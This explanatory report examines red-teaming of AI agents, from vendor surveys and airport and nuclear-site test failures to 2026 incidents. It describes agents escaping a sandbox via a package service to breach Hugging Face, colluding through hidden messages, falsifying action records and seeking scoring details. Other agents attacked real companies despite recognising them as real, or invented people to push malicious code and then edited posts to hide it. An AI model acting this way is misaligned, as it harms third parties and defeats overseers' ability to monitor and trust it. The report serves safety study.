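Surveys give a rough idea of how many organisations attack their own AI systems, but most come from companies that sell security products. In a survey of security chiefs by NeuralTrust, one such company, 19% conducted adversarial testing and 25% had no controls specific to AI, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents*. At least one question in NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) had 164 respondents. If the same number answered the question about testing, the 19% represents about 31 people, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 13% to 26%.

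THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026) gives a much lower figure. In a survey by Kiteworks, another vendor, only 6% of education organisations had conducted AI red teaming. The survey covered 225 security, IT and risk leaders in ten industries. If the industries were equally represented, about 22 respondents worked in education, and 6% of 22 is about one person. The full headline also gives the 6% as a share of "student-facing systems", although the survey counted organisations.

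Surveys that ask broader questions report higher figures. BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) describes a 2025 survey of just over 100 security leaders by the vendor SandboxAQ, in which 28% said their organisation had done a full security assessment specific to AI. Such an assessment might include an attack on the system, or only interviews and a document review.

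Some figures on AI and red teaming don't measure whether organisations attack their own AI agents. The SANS Institute (2026), which trains security professionals, surveyed 536 practitioners and 57 leaders and found that 61% used AI in red-team work, as the attacker's tool rather than the target. Kroll, a consultancy, reports that organisations spend an average of 13% of their AI budget on using AI to test security controls or on testing the models themselves. Because this figure combines both kinds of spending, a company could reach the average without attacking its own agent.

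Survey results also depend on who answers. Half of the leaders in the SANS survey reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, and the SANS Institute calls the gap between their answers and the practitioners' the sharpest disagreement in its data. Most of the other surveys asked only leaders, who may know that a policy exists but not whether anyone follows it. The vendors also have a reason to make the problem look urgent. Pentera sells security testing, and its *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 300 American security leaders, states in its introduction that adversarial testing has become a necessity.

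Despite these faults, the surveys that cover testing all found that most organisations don't do it. Forrester, a research firm that advises companies, reports anecdotally that its analysts had a series of calls about organisations that had launched a new AI agent without testing it at all. Even a superficial red-team exercise would be an improvement for these organisations. Forrester tells its clients that someone should at least use every feature before launch, and then spend a day trying to break the agent.

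### Airport tests that changed too little

Government records of older red teams, unlike the interviews and surveys, come from official investigators who compared the testers' complaints with other evidence. Before the attacks of September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was responsible for the security of American air travel. Its red team of special agents secretly tried to get past security at major airports in the United States and abroad. The team was meant to give the FAA realistic data, according to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures by federal employees.

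One of those agents, Bogdan Dzakovic, later alleged that FAA security officials in Washington had deliberately suppressed findings that reflected badly on the airline industry. The Transportation Department investigated, and Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta provided a report to the Special Counsel, who sent it to the President in March 2003 (U.S. Office of Special Counsel letter of 18 March). According to the office, the report confirmed that "gross mismanagement" of the red team had created a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

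Mismanagement differs from deliberate suppression. Officials can neglect a report without meaning to hide it if nobody has the job of acting on it. The result for passengers is much the same, but the remedies differ. A company can discipline someone who hides a finding, but to remedy neglect it has to assign each repair to a named person with a deadline. The official finding also does not establish that a well-managed red team would have prevented the attacks of September 2001.

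The FAA's testers were independent of the airlines and airports they tested, and they worked in secret under realistic conditions. The design was good by most of the standards now recommended for AI red teams. But the findings had to pass through managers who could choose not to act on them. A company has the same weakness if it hires an outside team to attack its agent and sends the report only to the manager responsible for launching it.

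Findings are usually easier to act on in software. An organisation may have to retrain thousands of people and buy new machines to correct a fault at airport checkpoints, whereas the shop can change a rule in its payment service and repeat the attack the same afternoon. A fault that remains in an agent for a year is therefore harder to excuse, unless it lies in the basic design, as it did in the weather software.

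### Guards who knew which wall

On 26 June 2003, a red team staged four simulated attacks on the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, where the United States stores enriched uranium and dismantles nuclear weapons. The site's managers needed realistic data for its security plan. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Nuclear Insecurity Under DOE*, the guards were expected to defeat two of the attacks. They defeated all four, and the Energy Department, which owns the site, began an investigation.

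The guards had seen computer simulations of the attacks the day before the test. The department's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, called the results "tainted and unreliable" (*Guards Cheated Nuke Security Drills*, 2004). His investigators learned that since the mid-1980s, guards had sometimes known in advance which building and wall the attackers would choose and whether they would create a diversion. Managers had also replaced less prepared guards with their best ones for the tests. The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* adds that people had put up barricades before a test and that guards had departed from their official response plan to do better.

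The damage went beyond four wasted drills. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), the test was meant to supply data for the site's security plan. Planners who believed the result would have thought the site safer than it was and might have moved guards elsewhere. Without a test, they would at least have known they lacked the data.

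Each of these tricks has a counterpart in tests of AI agents:

| At the nuclear site | With the shop's agent |
|---|---|
| Guards see the attack plans the day before | Engineers see the test emails and add a filter that blocks them |
| Managers send in their best guards | The shop submits a version with a better model than customers will get |
| Someone puts up barricades for the test | An engineer switches off store credit until the testers have left |
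| Guards depart from the official response plan | A clerk quietly approves each refund by hand during the test |

Some of this is easier to prevent when the system being tested is software. Testers can record exactly which model, instructions and tools they attacked, then check that customers are using the same ones. They can also repeat a test without warning the next night, whereas a mock assault on a nuclear site takes many people and careful safety arrangements. But even if every engineer keeps the plans secret, the model may detect the test by itself.

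The investigation began because the result was better than expected. Few companies would investigate a good result, and they can do so only if someone has predicted what the result would be. Before a retest, the shop's testers could write down how many of their 12 scenarios they expect to succeed. If they expect two and none succeeds, the repair may have worked better than they thought, but they should also check whether the engineers had seen the scenarios and whether the version they attacked is the one in use.

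Y-12 had a similar problem nine years later. After a security breach at the site in July 2012, the Energy Department sent inspectors to test the guards' skills and knowledge (Friedman, 2012, *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials*). The contractor that supplied the guards had obtained the written test in advance, so the inspectors had to postpone and rewrite it. The contractor's supervisors told investigators they hadn't noticed that the document was a test, although Oak Ridge Today reports that the header was "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key". Friedman's office found this explanation "not to be credible".

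Friedman also blamed the system for overseeing contractors at the site. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that runs Y-12, disagreed that its use of the system had contributed to the leak. If the problem was a few dishonest supervisors, the department could fix it by replacing them or their employer, and the contractor did later lose its contract at Y-12. If the oversight system was at fault, a new contractor would have the same reason to look at the test, since its contract would also depend on how well its guards performed.

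An outside company that builds the shop's agent would be in a similar position if the shop paid it only after the agent passed a security test. The shop would have to keep the test from the builder, even though the builder's engineers know the system best and will have to fix whatever fails. It could show them a few sample attacks while they work and keep the rest for the final test. Afterwards, the engineers will need to see the attacks that succeeded, so the shop will need new ones for the next version.

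## Incidents with deployed and tested agents

In 2026 an outside company broke into an AI platform that McKinsey's consultants used every day. A few months later, AI agents taking security tests attacked companies and people unconnected to the tests. Someone had usually tested or assessed the system before it failed, so readers can use the public accounts to compare the failure with what the earlier check covered.

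### An old flaw in a new platform

McKinsey launched its AI platform, Lilli, in 2023 so that staff could chat with AI models, search the firm's documents and set up their own assistants. On 28 February 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, used an AI agent to attack it. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started with only a web address and within two hours could read and change the entire production database. CodeWall says the database held 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts.

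The cause was an ordinary software flaw. Lilli had more than 200 points where other programs could connect to it. Of these, 22 required no login, and one of those 22 passed part of each request to the database unchecked, so an outsider could slip commands into a request. Programmers have known about this kind of flaw for decades, and a security director quoted in The Stack said it "wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core".

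But the database also stored Lilli's instructions, so an intruder could have altered the advice that Lilli gave to consultants without changing its code. If the shop had left its refund limit in the agent's instructions and stored them this way, an intruder could have raised the limit from $200 to $20,000.

CodeWall says that McKinsey's internal scanners had found no problems in more than two years of operation, and that a widely used free scanner also missed this flaw. Such tools look for this type of flaw, but here it was in an unusual part of the request. McKinsey (2026) doesn't mention earlier tests in its public statement, so it's unclear whether anyone had tried to break into Lilli by hand. A red team that only typed questions into the chat would almost certainly have missed the flaw.

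McKinsey confirmed the flaw and said it had fixed the problem within hours. Its investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that CodeWall or anyone else had accessed client data without permission. This doesn't necessarily contradict CodeWall, which lists what an intruder could have reached but says it looked only at what it needed to confirm the flaw. CodeWall also had a reason to make the discovery sound dramatic, since its post ends by inviting customers to get in touch.

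CodeWall says its agent itself suggested McKinsey as a target, citing the company's public policy on reporting flaws. Nobody at McKinsey had hired CodeWall or set the scope of its attack, so no manager could exclude the database or end the exercise early, as the managers of the Chinese weather software did. But this also meant that an outsider's program was attacking a live system unsupervised, and McKinsey had to trust CodeWall's account of what the program had done.

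Outsiders also find simpler faults. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes a researcher named Fowler who came across exposed databases that included voice recordings. The owners secured the databases soon after he reported them. The page calls this a familiar misconfiguration, made worse by logging every interaction with an AI system.

### A hacking test that reached a real company

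On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had got into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had carried out the intrusion.

The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that test whether a model can exploit a given weakness in software. They ran in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI let them install software through an internal package service, which was connected to the internet.

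Many of the problems were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible problems looked for ways to cheat, discovered that they could leave one another messages in the package service, and then used the service to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where agents ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

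The attack gained the agents nothing. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they had read the paper about ExploitGym and expected a second check on how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox. The clean test result gave OpenAI false confidence, and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service.

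OpenAI also had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the security response in July didn't understand how significant the messages were. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the routes it knew about. It restarted its security tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found new routes.

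The repair resembled the shop's first attempt to protect its order notes, which stopped only the version of the attack that the testers had already run. The decision in June is harder to explain as a technical problem, because the alert worked and people investigated it. Like the US Federal Aviation Administration, the organisation had the finding but didn't do enough about it.

OpenAI had monitors that checked its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI used hindsight to improve its monitors during the investigation, so the monitors' success on this incident may overstate how well they would detect an unfamiliar one.

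### What outside investigators could establish

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. The three spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response to both. The public therefore knows about the missed warnings mainly from OpenAI.

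OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators could say whether it had removed anything important, and they stated that it hadn't, except where the report noted otherwise. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

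Within those limits, Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and when they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents in the attack were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the scoring worked. A company that believed Fortune's explanation might hide the answers more carefully and expect that to prevent another attack.

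The investigation also found that in roughly 7% of the records, agents had made one tool call look like another. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. Testers normally rely on the record of an agent's actions, which is usually more trustworthy than its reply, but some of these agents had learned to falsify both. Checking such a record requires evidence the agents can't change, such as a network log on a separate machine.

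The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. These analyst agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading, and one described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. The remedy for such correlated errors is to use a different developer's model, but that might not have been possible with confidential records.

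According to The Decoder, METR argues that thorough investigations need more access than this, and that investigators should be able to run the models themselves, interview staff, and search the training data for signs of similar behaviour.

### When the prompt was wrong about the internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

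Irregular, a security-testing company, had built the test environments. In each exercise, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, which Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes to a human oversight. When Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its intended target, it found the real company and attacked it in four runs, gaining access to several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

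The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four runs and carried on. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it wasn't, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

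Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. The false instructions support that view, since a person told that every target was fictional might also have attacked a real one. The four runs with Opus 4.7 fit that view less well. Anthropic also notes that the most recent model behaved best, but warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that differed in many other ways.

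Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 records would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six, so the usual kind of audit would very likely have missed them all. Someone could have tested the connection directly in a few minutes by trying to contact an outside machine from inside the environment.

Reviewing everything also has limits. Goryachev (2026) reports in *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times* that the first review missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 collected login details from real systems. Anthropic found it in a later scan of about 481 million records. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all four incidents happened in tests that the same partner built.

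ComplexDiscovery, a news site, reports that the same partner, Irregular, also ran the environments in an incident that Meta disclosed and in a separate one involving OpenAI's models. An Irregular spokesperson said the Meta incident came from the same problem as Anthropic's. A mistake by one outside tester can therefore affect every developer that hires it.

### Agents with permission to use the internet

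In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of these to Mythos 5 and two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

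The agents never broke out of the part of the system that AISI had isolated, so this was not an escape. AISI had let them use the internet to download tools and hadn't explicitly forbidden them to contact people. It had accepted that risk with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Some runs contained an error that made the problem seem impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs without the error.

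If only one of the ten runs used Sol, the other nine were among Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 (3%) for Sol. These rates are less informative than they look because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages, as well as accounts and files that later agents found and used, so its behaviour could have raised the count for several others.

AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no program watching this test as it ran.

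Two facts count against the idea that the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products, which some commentators wondered about, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Hugging Face reported its intrusion before OpenAI knew it was responsible, and AISI has no model to sell. Developers can, however, benefit from a reputation for powerful models.

AISI says it had never before seen agents try to manipulate real people in this way, and a test with an artificial mailbox might not have revealed this behavior. But AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that the people were real, so open internet access created the danger without settling whether the agents knew they were being tested.

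### Isolation as an unverified claim

People can check whether a test is isolated, just as they can check any other claim about a computer system. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that a test was isolated without establishing that this was true. OpenAI tested its sandbox, but then exposed it to agents that were more persistent than its testers had been.

The shop's testers face the same question on a smaller scale with their copy of the agent. They agreed to stop if any message left the test system, but that rule works only if someone would notice. Before the first attack, they could have the copy send an email to an address they own and attempt a payment, then check the inbox and the real bank account. If either goes through, the copy isn't isolated. If neither does, the testers have ruled out only the routes they tried, so they also need a network log that the agent can't alter.

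Clearer instructions would also help. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were off limits. But OpenAI's experience suggests that clear instructions aren't enough for a difficult task. ExploitGym's instructions allowed only one route to the answer, and the agents put enormous effort into getting around this restriction, which, like the shop's original $200 limit, existed only in their instructions.

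In an adversarial test of a capable agent, the testers have to remove some of the model's safeguards to learn what it can do, which is why OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all ran these tests without the usual filters. The test environment therefore has to provide the protection that the filters normally would.

### What the organisations changed

All three organisations stopped tests soon after they recognised the problem. Anthropic halted its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review began. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and shut down the family of research models behind most of the attack. It also paused some training of models intended for release. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, while other research was slowly resuming.

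OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all tests and training that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For an alert of the most serious kind, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false. This rule directly addresses the decision of 27 June, because a run now stops when people are unsure. The rule will be harder to follow if there are many false alarms, and OpenAI has not applied it for long.

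OpenAI also recommends that organisations use their own AI agents as a permanent red team to check that their security boundaries hold. This would suit systems that change every day. But GPT-6 Astra made a poor effort on red-teaming tasks, which is a reason not to rely on such agents alone.

Anthropic published its findings, notified the organisations it could reach and later carried out the much larger scan. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automatically generated entry in a public incident monitor, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted training and reorganised some of its work. Anthropic announced on 30 July that it was discussing an outside review with METR, which would see all the relevant records. About a month later, Anthropic was still planning the review.

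AISI has promised tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each problem can be solved by the intended route. It is also searching its past tests for similar behaviour and intends to have METR review the incident. If both reviews go ahead, METR will have investigated all three organisations. It would be well placed to compare them, but a mistake in its methods could affect all three investigations, much as one company's configuration error affected several developers.

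### Setting the failures against the tests

| Incident | What failed | Earlier check | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey's Lilli | An outsider could send commands to the database | Internal scanners found nothing, according to CodeWall | CodeWall |
| Hugging Face | Agents escaped through the package service | OpenAI had tested the sandbox | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's tests | Test machines were connected to the internet | Neither company had carefully checked every connection | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
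| AISI's test | Agents misused access they were meant to have | AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models | AISI's security team |

At McKinsey and OpenAI, someone had tested for roughly the right kind of failure and missed it. Better or more persistent testers might have found it. The other two organisations relied on an assumption, so a more skilful attack on the model would not have helped unless someone had also questioned that assumption. Critical review is meant to do this, and it could have been as simple as asking what an agent might do with internet access besides download tools.

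Four incidents are too few to show how often testing fails, and they aren't a random sample. After the first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. The public learns about an incident only if someone notices it and decides to publish. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so those incidents would probably have stayed unknown without its review. The Lilli entry on the AI Incident Database's *McKinsey & Company* page cites a single report and describes the data exposure as alleged. There might have been no entry if CodeWall had told only McKinsey.

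Companies that search hardest for their own failures can end up with the worst public record. Anthropic reported more incidents after it searched more records, and a competitor that never searched would have reported none.

Failures that testing prevents are even harder to count. When the shop's engineers stopped refunds to new cards, they prevented the warehouse worker's theft, so no database will ever list it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 companies red-team their agents, and 2% of those have a serious incident in a year, compared with 10% of the 100 that don't. The public would see 18 incidents at companies that had tested and 10 at companies that hadn't. A reader who counted only incidents might conclude that red teaming was useless, although companies that did it had one-fifth of the risk. The lower risk wouldn't prove that red teaming made the difference either, because careful companies probably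 do many other things differently.
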